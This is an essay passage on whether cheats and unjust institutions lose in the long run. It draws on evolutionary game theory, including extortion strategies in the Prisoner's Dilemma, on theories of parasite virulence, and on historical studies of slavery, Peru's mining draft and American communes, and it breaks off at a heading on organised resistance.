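Mackie argued that justice as most people practise it, repaying good with good and evil with evil, resembles the grudger's strategy. Socrates and Jesus recommended repaying evil with good, which is roughly what a sucker does. Mackie wrote that "suckers are saints" and that they endanger everyone else by letting cheats prosper. He thought this gave some support to Nietzsche's complaint that Christian morality has a bad influence. He also thought the danger was small in practice, because two thousand years of preaching had produced very few people who consistently turn the other cheek.

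The model supports a weaker conclusion than this. While cheats are rare, the saints do no harm until they are a large majority. The birds also inherit their strategies, so kindness can't reform a cheat, though people who advise turning the other cheek often hope that it will. A person can also forgive injuries to herself while helping to stop thieves who rob her neighbours. Mackie warned against applying the model directly to human beings, but he thought that anyone who rejects its lesson should show where human life differs from the model.

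The model also leaves out Hume's knave. A bird that grooms for nine rounds and refuses in the tenth earns 21 from a grudger, who has no chance to retaliate. Grudgers earn only 20 from one another, so the knave's strategy spreads. Once it is common, a bird that stops grooming in the ninth round does better still, and this repeats with earlier and earlier rounds until no bird grooms at all. Theorists therefore usually assume that players never know which meeting will be their last.

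### Why no strategy wins for good

Even with no known last round, reciprocity is less secure than Axelrod's tournaments made it look. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy without a random element can resist every possible combination of rare newcomers. (A "pure" strategy is one that fixes every move without chance.)

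Suppose all the cloth traders play tit for tat, and two new kinds of trader appear. A suspicious trader plays tit for tat but starts by cheating. A tolerant trader cheats only after the other trader has cheated twice in a row. When a tit-for-tat trader meets a suspicious one, they take turns cheating each other forever, and each averages 2.5 per deal. A tolerant trader overlooks the suspicious trader's initial cheating and averages almost 3. Tit-for-tat and tolerant traders both earn 3 per deal from everybody else, so tolerance spreads. But once tolerant traders are common, someone who cheats in every second deal alternates between earning 5 and 3 from them, for an average of 4, and they never punish her.

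García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe how a strategy that does exactly as well as the common one can spread by chance and allow a third strategy to invade that could not have done so alone. In the simplest case, unconditional cooperators spread among tit-for-tat players, and unconditional cheaters then invade. García and van Veelen report that every equilibrium in the repeated game can be undermined in this way, and that more intelligent players would not prevent it, because the result holds for strategies of any complexity. They expect populations to alternate between cooperation and cheating over a long enough time.

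*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that if every player sometimes makes a mistake, a pure strategy can be evolutionarily stable, provided it is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes create situations that would otherwise never arise, so a strategy that responds worse to them no longer does equally well. But always cheating also passes this test, since nobody gains by being honest with someone who will cheat whatever happens, so mistakes can keep a market full of cheats stable as well as an honest one.

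How often a population cooperates in a model depends on the modellers' choices. In *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2025) studied a population of 20 with only three available strategies: always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat. Two of these never defect first. When they added every other strategy that depends on the opponent's last move, the population cooperated less. Models with a few hand-picked strategies can therefore make honesty look more successful than it would be if more strategies were available.

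Nowak (August 2026) reports a result much more favourable to honesty. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* simulates populations in which individuals sometimes copy more successful neighbours and sometimes adopt a random strategy. In populations of 100, cooperation kept collapsing when helping required a large sacrifice. In populations of 1,000, cooperation lasted nearly all the time if between one in 200 and one in 20 individuals tried a random strategy in each generation and success strongly affected whom people copied. With suitable settings, it survived even when the helper gave up 0.997 points and the other player gained only 1.

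Nowak found that cooperation usually ends because reciprocators drift into being too lenient, much as suckers drift back among Dawkins's birds. In a large population with plenty of random change, many kinds of reciprocator coexist, and this variety slows the drift. Random change also shortens periods of cheating by producing the few reciprocators who can start cooperating with each other. But too much random change overwhelms selection, and cooperation declines again.

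This is probably the best theoretical evidence that cheats lose in the long run, but it applies only to cheats who can't leave before their victims find out. Each pair in the simulation plays indefinitely and remembers at least the last round. The review *Game theory in biology* also finds it unclear whether repeated games of this sort match the interactions that organisms typically have.

When meetings are not repeated, cheats may settle into a permanent minority. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2026) models people who meet once but know each other's reputations. Its reciprocators help people with good reputations, pass on help they have received, and pay to punish people with bad reputations. A person who helps a cheat without having just received help gets a bad reputation. The notebook *Ethics, Game Theory and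 Biology* describes a similar arrangement as a contract in which everybody agrees to hit the first person who hits anyone else.

In this model, the population ends up with either only cheats or a stable mixture of reciprocators and cheats. If nobody punishes, the share of reciprocators in the mixture is (*b* − 2*c*)/(*b* − *c*), where *b* is the benefit of help and *c* is its cost. With the birds' figures of *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, half the population cheats permanently. If *b* is 10 instead, one in nine does. Punishment reduces the number of cheats, and if it is effective enough and its cost is low enough, the average person is better off even after subtracting that cost.

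Sasaki and Uchida call the remaining cheats a shield for cooperation. While cheats remain, indiscriminate helpers keep helping the wrong people, lose their good reputations and are punished. If the cheats disappeared, indiscriminate helpers would do as well as reciprocators and could spread by chance, giving the next cheats easy victims. *Integrating upstream and downstream reciprocity stabilizes cooperator-defector coexistence* (2025) contains a related proof that, in group projects, indiscriminate helpers die out while reciprocators and cheats persist together. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025), the balance is less steady. Conditional cooperators decline when there are no cheats to guard against, cheating then surges, and conditional cooperators recover because they cope with cheats better than anyone else.

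If these models are roughly correct, a small amount of cheating may be a permanent feature of healthy societies. That is a problem for the view that what lasts is right, since cheats last as long as the people who punish them. It is less of a problem for the reliability claim, because honest people can still do well among cheats. In the stable mixture, though, cheats and reciprocators earn the same, so honesty brings no advantage over cheating.

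### Extortion

The strategies discussed so far either cheat or reciprocate. A player can also cooperate just enough to make it worthwhile for the other player to submit. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson proved that such a player can force her gains to be a fixed multiple of her opponent's, whatever the opponent does.

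In the cloth traders' game, two cheats get 1 each. An extortioner who wants her surplus over 1 to be three times her partner's can base each move on the previous round. She is honest with probability 11/13 if both were honest, 1/2 if she was honest and her partner cheated, and 7/26 if she cheated and her partner was honest. If both cheated, she cheats again.

Suppose her partner is always honest. The extortioner is then honest in 7 deals out of 11, so she averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5)/11, or about 3.73, and he averages 21/11, or about 1.91. Her surplus over 1 is three times his. He can't earn more by cheating, because her rules keep his surplus at a third of hers, so anything that reduces hers also reduces his. If he always cheats, he gets 1. A partner who adjusts his conduct to earn more will therefore end up being completely honest with someone who regularly cheats him.

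If a partner realises he is being extorted, his one other option is to refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs, in the hope that the extortioner will settle for a smaller share. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum, and point out that refusing is useless if the extortioner has fixed her strategy.

Extortion is a parasitic strategy that does badly against itself. If each of two players forces her own surplus above 1 to be three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, so they get 1 each, as two cheats would. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) makes the same point about a related coercive strategy, which holds every opponent's average to 2. That strategy wins each match by about 2.45 to 2 against players who repeat a move that worked and change one that didn't. But those players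 average 3 with one another, while the coercive players average 2 with one another and die out in the simulations.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that extortioners were never the most common type in a large population. They helped cooperation spread, because they could displace outright cheats and then lose to more cooperative players. In a very small population extortion persisted, since a player there can succeed by making her few rivals worse off.

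Extortioners can escape this problem in two ways. One is to recognise each other. Adami and Hintze gave their coercive players a tag, which let them cooperate with each other and coerce everyone else. Against unconditional cheats, the tagged players took over once they made up more than 20% of the population. When their opponents also learned to recognise the tag, and to cooperate only among themselves, the tagged players had to make up more than 69%. Adami and Hintze therefore expect the advantage to be short-lived, though their argument assumes that the victims can learn to recognise the tag too.

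The other way for extortioners to succeed is never to play against their own kind. Hilbe and colleagues consider two separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes living inside them, or rulers and subjects. Rulers play only against subjects, so extortionate rulers never meet each other, however common they become. An extortionate ruler must also be slow to change. Subjects who learn quickly discover that they do better by giving in, but a ruler who learned quickly would be tempted to cheat all the time, and the subjects would stop cooperating. In one simulation by Hilbe and colleagues, the slower population ended up with more than 90% of the gains from cooperation.

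This is a serious exception to the rule that parasites lose. When people say that injustice fails, they usually mean this sort of exploitation, in which one class lives off another. Nothing in the model makes such an arrangement collapse. It would have to collapse for reasons the model leaves out, such as the subjects escaping or rebelling, or neighbouring societies without such a class growing stronger.

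### How much harm a parasite does

Most real parasites don't bargain with their hosts. A virus, for example, can't remember how a particular rabbit treated it. So biologists have developed a separate theory of *virulence*, the harm a parasite does to its host.

For much of the twentieth century, many biologists believed that parasites evolve to become harmless, because a parasite that kills its host destroys its own home. This is a scientific version of the popular argument that parasitic strategies lose in the long run. Since around 1980, biologists have mostly replaced it with the idea of a trade-off. A parasite must copy itself to spread, and copying itself harms the host. A parasite that does very little harm keeps its host alive but infects few others, while one that does a great deal of harm infects others quickly but soon kills its host.

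Let *a* be the rate at which the parasite kills infected hosts, and let *m* be the rate at which infections end for other reasons, such as recovery or death from something else. An infection then lasts 1/(*m* + *a*) on average. Suppose the rate of transmission grows as the square root of *a*, so that doubling the harm raises transmission by about 41%. The number of new infections from each infected host is then proportional to

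√*a*/(*m* + *a*).

This is largest when *a* = *m*, because the relative gain in transmission from a little more harm, 1/(2*a*), then equals the relative loss of time, 1/(*m* + *a*).

| Harm *a*, compared with *m* | Spread, compared with the maximum | Infected hosts that the parasite kills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/100 | 20% | 1% |
| 1/4 | 80% | 20% |
| Equal | 100% | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% | 80% |
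| 100 times | 20% | 99% |

Under these assumptions, the most successful parasite kills half the hosts it infects. A parasite that kills 99% of them, or only 1%, loses to one that kills closer to half. Selection changes how much harm parasites do but doesn't eliminate it, because each parasite loses only to another parasite.

The result depends on how transmission changes with harm. If doubling the harm doubled transmission, spread would be proportional to *a*/(*m* + *a*), which keeps rising as *a* rises, so selection would favour ever deadlier parasites. If harm had no effect on transmission, the most successful parasite would be harmless. The formula also implies that parasites evolve to be more harmful in hosts that are likely to die soon anyway, because a larger *m* raises the best level of harm for the parasite. It assumes that only one strain infects each host. When several strains share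 a host, a less harmful strain leaves more for its competitors, so they may all evolve to do more harm than would be best for any of them alone.

Myxomatosis is an unusually clear example because people started the epidemic on purpose. In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control the country's rabbits. The strain they used killed over 99% of laboratory rabbits, usually within two weeks. Mosquitoes carry the virus from the sores of living rabbits, so a rabbit that died quickly passed it on for only a few days. By the mid-1950s the most common strains were somewhat milder, killing between 70% and 95% of laboratory rabbits and taking longer to do so. The mildest strains did not take over, because rabbits that recovered quickly also passed on less virus.

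The rabbits evolved too. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues infected wild rabbits with a virus of constant strength, and found that deaths in one district fell from about 90% to about 25% in roughly seven years. But in 2017 Peter Kerr and colleagues reported that many viruses collected in the 1990s killed laboratory rabbits through a new kind of rapid collapse, which seemed to follow from suppression of the immune system. The virus had apparently become more dangerous as the rabbits became harder to kill, and both are still present in Australia after seventy-five years.

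A contagious cancer of dogs has lasted far longer. Unlike the cells of an ordinary cancer, its cells can pass from one animal to another, mainly during mating. They all descend from a single dog, which lived between 4,000 and 8,500 years ago by a 2019 estimate. The tumours rarely kill, and in some dogs the immune system eventually destroys them, but they do not benefit their hosts. By contrast, a contagious facial cancer of Tasmanian devils, which spreads by biting, kills nearly every animal that catches it and has reduced affected populations by around 80% since the 1990s.

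A parasite can even wipe out a host species and survive, if it can live in other species. In 2019, biologists blamed a skin fungus for the probable extinction of 90 amphibian species. The fungus survives because it also infects frogs that tolerate it. So the argument that parasites ruin themselves by ruining their hosts works only for parasites that cannot move to other hosts. It doesn't work for the cheating trader, who can move to another town.

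### Practices that spread like parasites

Dawkins suggested that ideas, tunes and customs also copy themselves as people imitate one another, and he called them memes. A custom may therefore spread because it is good at spreading, whether or not it helps the people who have it. Dawkins's examples included belief in a god and in hell fire, which on this view might spread from person to person as smallpox does. Mackie added the example of the phrase "the law of the jungle". Rudyard Kipling coined it for the rules by which wolves cooperate, but it spread far more successfully with almost the opposite meaning.

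How a practice spreads affects how much harm it can do. Suppose children learn a practice only from their parents, and it reduces the number of surviving children by 30%. Its share of the population shrinks by about 30% per generation, to under 3% of the original share after ten generations. If one in every two followers also converts an outsider, the number of followers instead grows by about 20% per generation while outsiders are plentiful, and is about six times as large after ten. A practice that left its followers childless could still spread if each of them converted more than one other person.

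Biology has many examples of the first route. Mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They pass from mother to child, so they can persist only if the mother has children, and they have become indispensable. One might infer that old family traditions are probably good for people, while fashions that spread between strangers are probably bad for them. This would support Hayek's trust in inherited rules and count against the common charge that traditional religions are viruses of the mind.

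Mitochondria also show what is wrong with the rule. Fathers don't pass them on, so anything that helps daughters at the expense of sons can benefit them. In many plants, mitochondrial genes stop the flowers from producing working pollen, which prevents the plant from fathering offspring. What parents pass to their children tends to benefit the line that passes it on, and it may harm other people. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about nine hundred years because a girl with natural feet was less likely to marry well. The practice may have helped families secure grandchildren, but it crippled millions of women. It largely ended within a few decades, after reformers persuaded families to promise one another not to require it of brides.

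That campaign spread between strangers, as do most scientific discoveries and most of what schools teach. People choose whom to copy, so these don't spread at random. A student who can tell which mathematicians are good can learn from them without being related to them, and if she becomes good herself, others will learn from her. Harmful habits also spread between unrelated people. Smoking passed mostly between friends and workmates, and by 1948 about four in five British men smoked. Selection among families would hardly have reduced it, since most of those it kills have already raised their children. Research, which also spread between strangers, did reduce it, and fewer than one in six British men smoke today.

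This kind of learning also rewards people who merely look worth copying. When students can't tell good mathematicians from impressive frauds, the frauds gain followers, who learn how to impress. Gauthier's cooperators face the same difficulty, since they prosper only if they recognise each other well enough that opportunists can't often deceive them.

Trade between strangers has a similar history. Where people deal only with neighbours, an honest merchant who brings cheap cloth from elsewhere makes a large profit and benefits everybody. But swindlers will come too, and customers used to dealing with neighbours may not know how to be suspicious, which puts them in the position of Dawkins's suckers. This suggests that a society with a lot of trade among strangers should gradually lose its trust.

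Markets do not clearly weaken cooperation, and some evidence suggests they strengthen it. The economist Samuel Bowles argues in *The Moral Economy* (2016) that market societies often have strong habits of cooperation. Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported in 2010 that, in experiments across fifteen small societies, people who bought more of their food in markets offered larger shares of money to anonymous members of their community. One explanation is that market protections such as courts, credit records and seller ratings give strangers the kind of information neighbours already have. Another is that people in markets deal with many strangers, find that most keep their word, and come to expect it.

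But the cause may run in the other direction, since people who already trust strangers find it easier to set up markets. Wealth may also explain some of the difference, because rich people can better afford to be cheated occasionally. Trust among neighbours also differs from trust in outsiders, and a small town may have a lot of the first but little of the second. Comparing societies at one moment can't separate these explanations. To find out whether open trade uses up the trust it depends on, economists would need to follow many societies for several generations.

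Pyramid schemes show that parasitism may persist even if every parasite eventually fails. Members of these schemes earn money by recruiting others. If each member has to recruit six more, the thirteenth round needs about 13 billion people, more than are alive, so every scheme must collapse. In the mid-1990s, perhaps two-thirds of Albanians put money into schemes that paid old investors with new investors' deposits. When the schemes failed in 1997, the unrest that followed killed around 2,000 people. Schemes of this kind have failed in the same way for more than a century, but people still start new ones, because founders can leave before the collapse and there are always people who have not yet lost money in one.

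## Whether unjust institutions fail: the historical evidence

In the model of extortionate rulers, exploitation could continue forever unless something outside the model, such as a rebellion or a stronger neighbour, ended it. Theodore Parker, a Unitarian minister in Boston who campaigned against slavery, was sure that something always would end it. In a sermon of 1852 he described the moral universe as a long arc. He wrote that he could see only a little of it, but that "from what I see I am sure it bends towards justice". Martin Luther King popularised a shorter version.

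Parker said that he could not work out the curve by sight and relied on his conscience for the rest. He thought justice governs people as gravity governs matter, so that individuals and nations can depart from it for a time but not permanently, and that justice could fail only if God failed. In *About That Arc* (2019), a sermon from Theodore Parker Unitarian Universalist Church, Anne Bancroft points out that the famous version leaves God out. Without God, Parker's forecast needs an earthly mechanism. Parker had much less confidence in people. He thought no government would last a year if most of its subjects knew how selfish it was, which suggests that ignorance can keep an unjust government going for a long time.

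To be testable, the claim that unjust institutions fail must also include a deadline. When Parker died in May 1860, almost four million people were slaves in the United States, more than five times as many as in 1790. Slavery there ended five years later, but if it had lasted until 1960, his admirers could still have said that the arc of the moral universe is long. History News Network's *Does the Arc of the Universe Bend Toward Justice?* adds that people who think victory is certain may wait for it instead of working for it.

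Evidence could count against the more modest claim that unjust institutions tend to end sooner than comparable just ones, partly because they are unjust. Testing this claim requires a definition of "unjust" that doesn't mention failure. It also requires a comparison with just institutions, because nearly every institution ends, as both Rome's slave estates and its public baths did.

Even this claim is hard to test. Suppose a just institution has a 10% chance of ending in any century and an unjust one has a 20% chance. A historian who followed twenty of each for a century would have a one in four chance of finding that the unjust ones ended no more often than the just ones. Real institutions also influence one another, so twenty slave societies that gave up slavery after British pressure are not twenty separate pieces of evidence.

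### Cohen's explanation of the end of slavery

In *The arc of the moral universe*, the philosopher Joshua Cohen (1997) gave a secular argument that slavery, the case Parker cared about most, ended partly because it was unjust.

Before considering whether slavery would last, Cohen looked at the slaves' interests. Like other people, they wanted material well-being, control over their own lives and the respect of others, and slavery denied them all three. In his view, this made slavery unjust, because people with these interests could never have agreed to it freely and with full information.

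Cohen next argues that the conflict between slavery and the slaves' interests made slavery less viable than its rivals. Slaves had little reason to work well unless somebody was watching, and some ran away or rebelled. Their owners had to pay for overseers and patrols, and in wartime the enemy could recruit the slaves. Cohen thought these problems put slave societies at a disadvantage when they competed with societies that relied on free labour. The features that made slavery unjust therefore also weakened it, so its injustice helps explain why it ended.

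A simple example shows how much slavery could reduce the number of soldiers a country can send to fight. Suppose two countries each have a million people and can put a tenth of their free population into an army. One has no slaves and raises 100,000 soldiers. In the other, 40% of the people are slaves, so it raises 60,000, and if a quarter of those soldiers have to stay home to guard the slaves, only 45,000 can fight.

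The American Civil War supports this step, although less neatly. About 3.5 million of the Confederacy's 9 million people were slaves. In 1862 its congress excused one white man from military service on each plantation with at least twenty slaves, largely to keep the slaves under control. Around half a million slaves escaped to the Union side during the war. About 180,000 black soldiers, most of them former slaves, served in the Union army. But slaves also grew the Confederacy's food and dug its fortifications, which let it send an unusually large share of its white men to fight. Slavery helped the Confederate army at first and hurt it more as Union troops came closer, because slaves could then escape to them.

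Slaves also ended slavery themselves in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, where they rebelled in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804. In Jamaica, up to 60,000 slaves rebelled at Christmas 1831. The colonial government crushed the revolt, but the revolt helped persuade the British Parliament that slavery would be expensive to keep, and Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833.

### Slavery's long life and its profits

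The most obvious evidence against Cohen is how long slavery lasted. The laws of Hammurabi, from about 1750 BC, prescribed death for anyone who sheltered a runaway slave, so slaves were resisting and owners were organising against them some 3,600 years before the United States abolished slavery. The slaves who followed Spartacus defeated several Roman armies between 73 and 71 BC, but Roman slavery continued for centuries afterwards. Mauritania abolished slavery by law only in 1981, and the International Labour Organization estimated that 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021.

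Slaves resisted for thousands of years, so their resistance can't by itself explain why slavery ended in most of the Americas within a century. Cohen can reasonably answer that resistance was a permanent weakness of slavery that mattered once other things had changed. But that makes resistance a much poorer basis for forecasts, because an institution can apparently survive this weakness for longer than any state has existed.

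Economic historians have also found that slavery was profitable when it ended. In 1958 Alfred Conrad and John Meyer compared what an American slaveholder paid for a slave with the value of the cotton and children the slave would produce. They concluded that owning slaves was about as profitable as other investments. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman argued in *Time on the Cross* (1974) that large plantations were more efficient than northern family farms. Critics such as Paul David and Gavin Wright replied that this comparison largely reflected high cotton prices around 1860 and the very long hours slaves were forced to work. Few historians now deny that slavery was profitable, which matters more here than whether it was efficient. Slave prices rose steeply in the 1850s, and buyers would not have paid 1860 prices for children unless they expected slavery to last for decades.

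Historians have had a similar dispute about British abolition. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once the West Indian colonies had lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain abolished its slave trade in 1807 while the plantations were still growing. When Parliament freed the slaves, it paid their owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and paid the slaves nothing.

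Slavery's profitability doesn't refute Cohen, because an institution can enrich its owners while weakening their country, as slavery did in the Confederacy. But its profitability does refute the popular idea that slavery was dying because it had become unprofitable. Slavery ended through war in the United States and by a vote in the British colonies. If the Union had lost, slavery would probably have lasted much longer, even though it would have been just as unjust and met the same resistance.

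Blake (2012), reviewing Cohen's *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, raises two further doubts. First, people are good at persuading themselves that an unjust institution is just. He thinks economic inequality in the United States is unjust, but many people who are worse off because of it support it, so knowing that it is unjust gives us almost no help in predicting how long it will last. Second, it can be unclear what counts as the end of an institution. After federal troops left the South in 1877, many of the features that had made slavery repugnant came back under the segregation laws known as Jim Crow. In Louisiana, the number of registered black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. A historian who dates the end of the injustice to 1865 will get a much shorter lifespan than one who dates it to the 1960s.

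### Whether injustice does any explaining

A moral explanation uses a moral term such as "unjust" to explain why something happened. *Moral Explanations* distinguishes the claim that injustice contributed to the end of slavery, a claim about one historical event, from the claim that societies tend towards just institutions because those institutions are just. Cohen's argument about slavery supports the first kind of claim, whereas Parker needed the second.

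Critics say that the word "unjust" adds nothing even to the first explanation, in which slaves resisted because they wanted food, freedom and respect, and their resistance was costly. Someone who thought there were no moral facts could accept every part of that explanation.

Cohen replied that calling slavery unjust adds information, and a comparison with prisons suggests what that information might be. Prisons frustrate the prisoners' interest in freedom, and prisoners sometimes riot or escape, but nobody expects this to end prisons. Slaves had a complaint that other people could recognise as fair. That helps explain why they found allies, and why slaveholders who had to defend themselves in public kept losing support.

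The critic can answer that the allies' beliefs about slavery explain what they did, whether or not those beliefs were true. Railton has a response that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2007) compares this response to saying that a bridge collapsed because it was not up to standard, which can be true even if nobody noticed the fault. If a society systematically ignores the interests of some group, discontent may build up even before anyone calls the arrangement unjust.

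Railton's response works if injustice consists in ignoring people's interests. Those who doubt this will say that the explanation is about interests and only uses moral vocabulary. Leiter (2001), in *Moral facts and best explanations*, objects that moral realists have not shown that moral facts belong in the best account of the world. Sinclair (2011), in *The explanationist argument for moral realism*, accepts that moral explanations may sometimes be good, but denies that this would prove that the moral facts realists believe in exist.

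Whether injustice tends to fail depends on whether the features that make institutions unjust also make them weak, so we can study that question without settling the dispute. On Cohen's account, these features weaken an institution when its victims can undermine it by working badly, running away, fighting or winning allies. The account gives no reason to expect an early end to injustices whose victims are few, isolated or unable to do any of these things.

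### Three studies of long spans

Historians can argue about single cases indefinitely, but some economists and anthropologists have measured outcomes across many places, over centuries in two of the studies below. None of these studies tested whether injustice fails, but each provides evidence about who is harmed by it.

Nathan Nunn's *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008) combined shipping records with documents recording slaves' ethnic origins to estimate how many people each of 52 modern African countries lost between 1400 and 1900 to the four slave trades, across the Atlantic, the Indian Ocean, the Red Sea and the Sahara. Countries that lost more people relative to their land area were poorer in 2000. A country that lost twice as many people for its size had an income roughly 7% lower on average.

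Nunn found that the areas that sold the most slaves had been among the more densely populated and developed, rather than already poor. He also compared countries by their distance from the places that bought slaves. Countries nearer the sugar islands of the Caribbean were more likely to lose people, and Nunn assumed that this distance did not affect their later income in any other way. This method gave an estimate of the harm that was, if anything, larger. He later calculated that without the slave trades, about 72% of the present income gap between Africa and the rest of the world would not exist.

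That last figure is a lot to infer from 52 data points. Margherita Bottero and Björn Wallace repeated the analysis for earlier years and found almost no relationship between slave exports and incomes in 1960. The relationship became clear only from about 1970, which is puzzling if the damage had been there for a century. Supporters of Nunn can reply that colonial rule may have hidden differences between countries that independence revealed. Morgan Kelly's *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) raised a problem for all research of this kind. Neighbouring places resemble each other in many ways, so two unrelated geographical patterns can look strongly connected. Kelly examined 27 studies that trace present conditions to the distant past, and found that in most of them randomly generated patterns predicted the present about as well as the historical cause did.

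If Nunn is right, the slave trades did lasting damage, mostly to the societies that lost people. Those who did the selling also suffered some of it, because kidnapping and raiding made neighbours distrust one another. A 2011 study by Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon found that Africans whose ancestors had suffered most from the trades still trusted their relatives and neighbours less. The comparison does not include the European merchants and American planters who bought the slaves.

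Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010) has a more convincing design. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish government required over 200 communities in Peru and Bolivia to send a seventh of their adult men to work in the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica. This draft, the mita, applied inside a fixed boundary. Dell compared districts just inside and just outside the boundary, along a stretch where the land and the people had been similar. Almost two hundred years after the draft ended, households inside the boundary consumed about 25% less, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher.

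The draft therefore lasted for 239 years, and its victims' descendants are still worse off because of it. The Spanish crown and the mine owners took the silver. Dell explains the gap between the districts by where large landowners settled. The government kept them out of the area inside the boundary because they would have competed with the mines for labour. Outside it, they built estates called haciendas, which worked their peasants hard, but they also used their influence to get roads that still help the districts around them. Dell was comparing one harsh system with another, so the districts that did better were not examples of justice. Some of the gap may also reflect who left, since many people fled to escape the draft.

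Richard Sosis's studies of communes come closer to measuring success as persistence. In 2000 he published data on 200 communes founded in the United States, mostly in the nineteenth century, whose members shared work and usually property. Twenty years after their founding, 39% of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6% of the secular ones. In 2003, Sosis and Eric Bressler counted the sacrifices that 83 communes demanded, such as giving up alcohol, certain foods or contact with outsiders. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but extra demands made no difference among secular communes.

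Sosis's explanation is that demanding rules keep out people who want to live off the others' work. Believers are less likely than secular members to ask whether a rule such as a ban on coffee is worthwhile. The explanation fits the models of cheating, in which cooperation lasts where cheats are easy to recognise. But the causation may run the other way, since only a commune with loyal members can demand much of them. Communes also failed because of debts, fires and the deaths of founders.

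The communes that lasted were not noticeably more just than those that broke up. Some of the survivors gave their leaders enormous power over whom members could marry or speak to. When a commune failed because too many members shirked, the shirkers lost their free meals, but the members who had worked hard or handed over their savings lost more. Sosis's evidence shows that groups need to control cheating to last, but gangs and conquering armies can do that too.

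Philipp Ager, Leah Boustan and Katherine Eriksson (2021) did follow wrongdoers and their families, with discouraging results. They compared white southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but held different shares of their wealth in slaves. Emancipation destroyed the wealth held in slaves, and by 1870 the larger slaveholders were much poorer than the rest. Their sons had almost caught up by 1900, and their grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. Marriages and connections among the old elite may have helped. The slaveholders themselves lost wealth, but their families' loss lasted about a generation, much less time than the effects Dell measured in Peru.

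### Whether institutions drive moral improvement

Even if wrongdoers often keep their gains, people may be getting better at abolishing unjust practices. Torture, slavery and hereditary rule had far more public defenders in 1700 than they do now. Philosophers disagree about why these practices lost support, and whether the trend is likely to continue depends on the explanation.

In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer defends a modest version of Parker's arc. He thinks social change is biased towards moral improvement, but that it has no final destination and nothing guarantees the improvement. His slogan, "things refuse to be mismanaged long", comes from Ralph Waldo Emerson (1841), whose friend Parker used the same words in his sermon. Sauer thinks the improvement happens mostly in institutions, not in people's heads. New knowledge debunks a prejudice, a protest movement wins a right, or a group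 grows until it has to cooperate with people it used to exclude. Courts, schools and laws then preserve the gain, so the next generation starts from there. Growing societies, for example, tend to share the benefits of cooperation with more people and on fairer terms.

The claim is hard to test with only one world history. Suppose that each generation has a 60% chance of taking a step towards justice and a 40% chance of taking a step away. After ten generations, or about 250 years, there is a 63% chance of overall progress, a 20% chance of no net change and a 17% chance of overall decline. If steps in both directions were equally likely, the chance of overall progress would still be 38%. So improvement over 250 years should make us somewhat more confident that there is a bias towards justice, but it can't establish one, and several centuries of decline wouldn't refute it.

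Sauer therefore relies on the mechanism, whose weak point is that institutions preserve bad rules and ideas as well as good ones. Courts enforced segregation laws and the property rights of slaveholders, and schools taught racial theories. Sauer needs to explain why gains should be easier to preserve than losses. One plausible reason is that people who have acquired a right will fight hard to keep it, though slaveholders also fought hard to keep what they had. Another is that people who see that an oppressive rule is unnecessary elsewhere stop accepting it at home.

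Over the last few centuries, many societies have moved towards the same liberal values. The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks the best explanation is that those values are objectively correct and people are gradually discovering this. If he is right, justice has an advantage over injustice like the one true theories have over false ones in science.

Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, explains the same trend without appealing to moral truth. Many people support liberal rules out of self-interest. Prosperous societies are also better at suppressing violence, and people who feel safe find it easier to sympathise with others. Cofnas thinks rulers can impose almost any system of norms, but that a system is less stable if it frustrates many people's basic desires, because they resist it. This mechanism is very close to Cohen's, but it doesn't refer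 to injustice. Cofnas adds that which norms win depends largely on the balance of power between factions, so liberal values would lose ground if the majority lost its power.

*Contra Huemer On Morals*, a dialogue by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, stresses the role of wealth. One of its two speakers notes that western countries colonised more and more of the world from about 1450, so by Huemer's reasoning a philosopher in 1750 would have concluded that history tends towards colonialism. The speaker adds that leaders everywhere also came to dress more plainly, yet nobody takes this as evidence of an objectively correct way to dress. The speaker attributes the change to cheap cloth, which made finery useless for showing off.

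The speaker in the dialogue argues that wealth changes morals partly by removing temptations. Rich people rarely shoplift, because they have little to gain. Most defenders of American slavery lived where cotton would grow, and most opponents lived where it wouldn't, so the speaker suggests that the North was virtuous because it hadn't been tempted. The speaker also predicts that people will start to respect animals once somebody invents good artificial meat, and that a collapse of civilisation would quickly bring back the old morality.

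The cotton line is a good point, since New York had more than 20,000 slaves in 1790 and gave up slavery when it was no longer very profitable. Britain fits much less well. Its sugar colonies were still very valuable, and it spent heavily on compensation and on a naval campaign against other countries' slave traders. Wealth also doesn't always make people gentler. Free white southerners were among the richest people in the world in 1860, and Germany was one of the richest countries in 1933. The dialogue doesn't claim that wealth explains everything. But if it explains much, the reliability claim holds only while prosperity lasts, and the injustice of these institutions isn't why they failed.

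### Organised resistance

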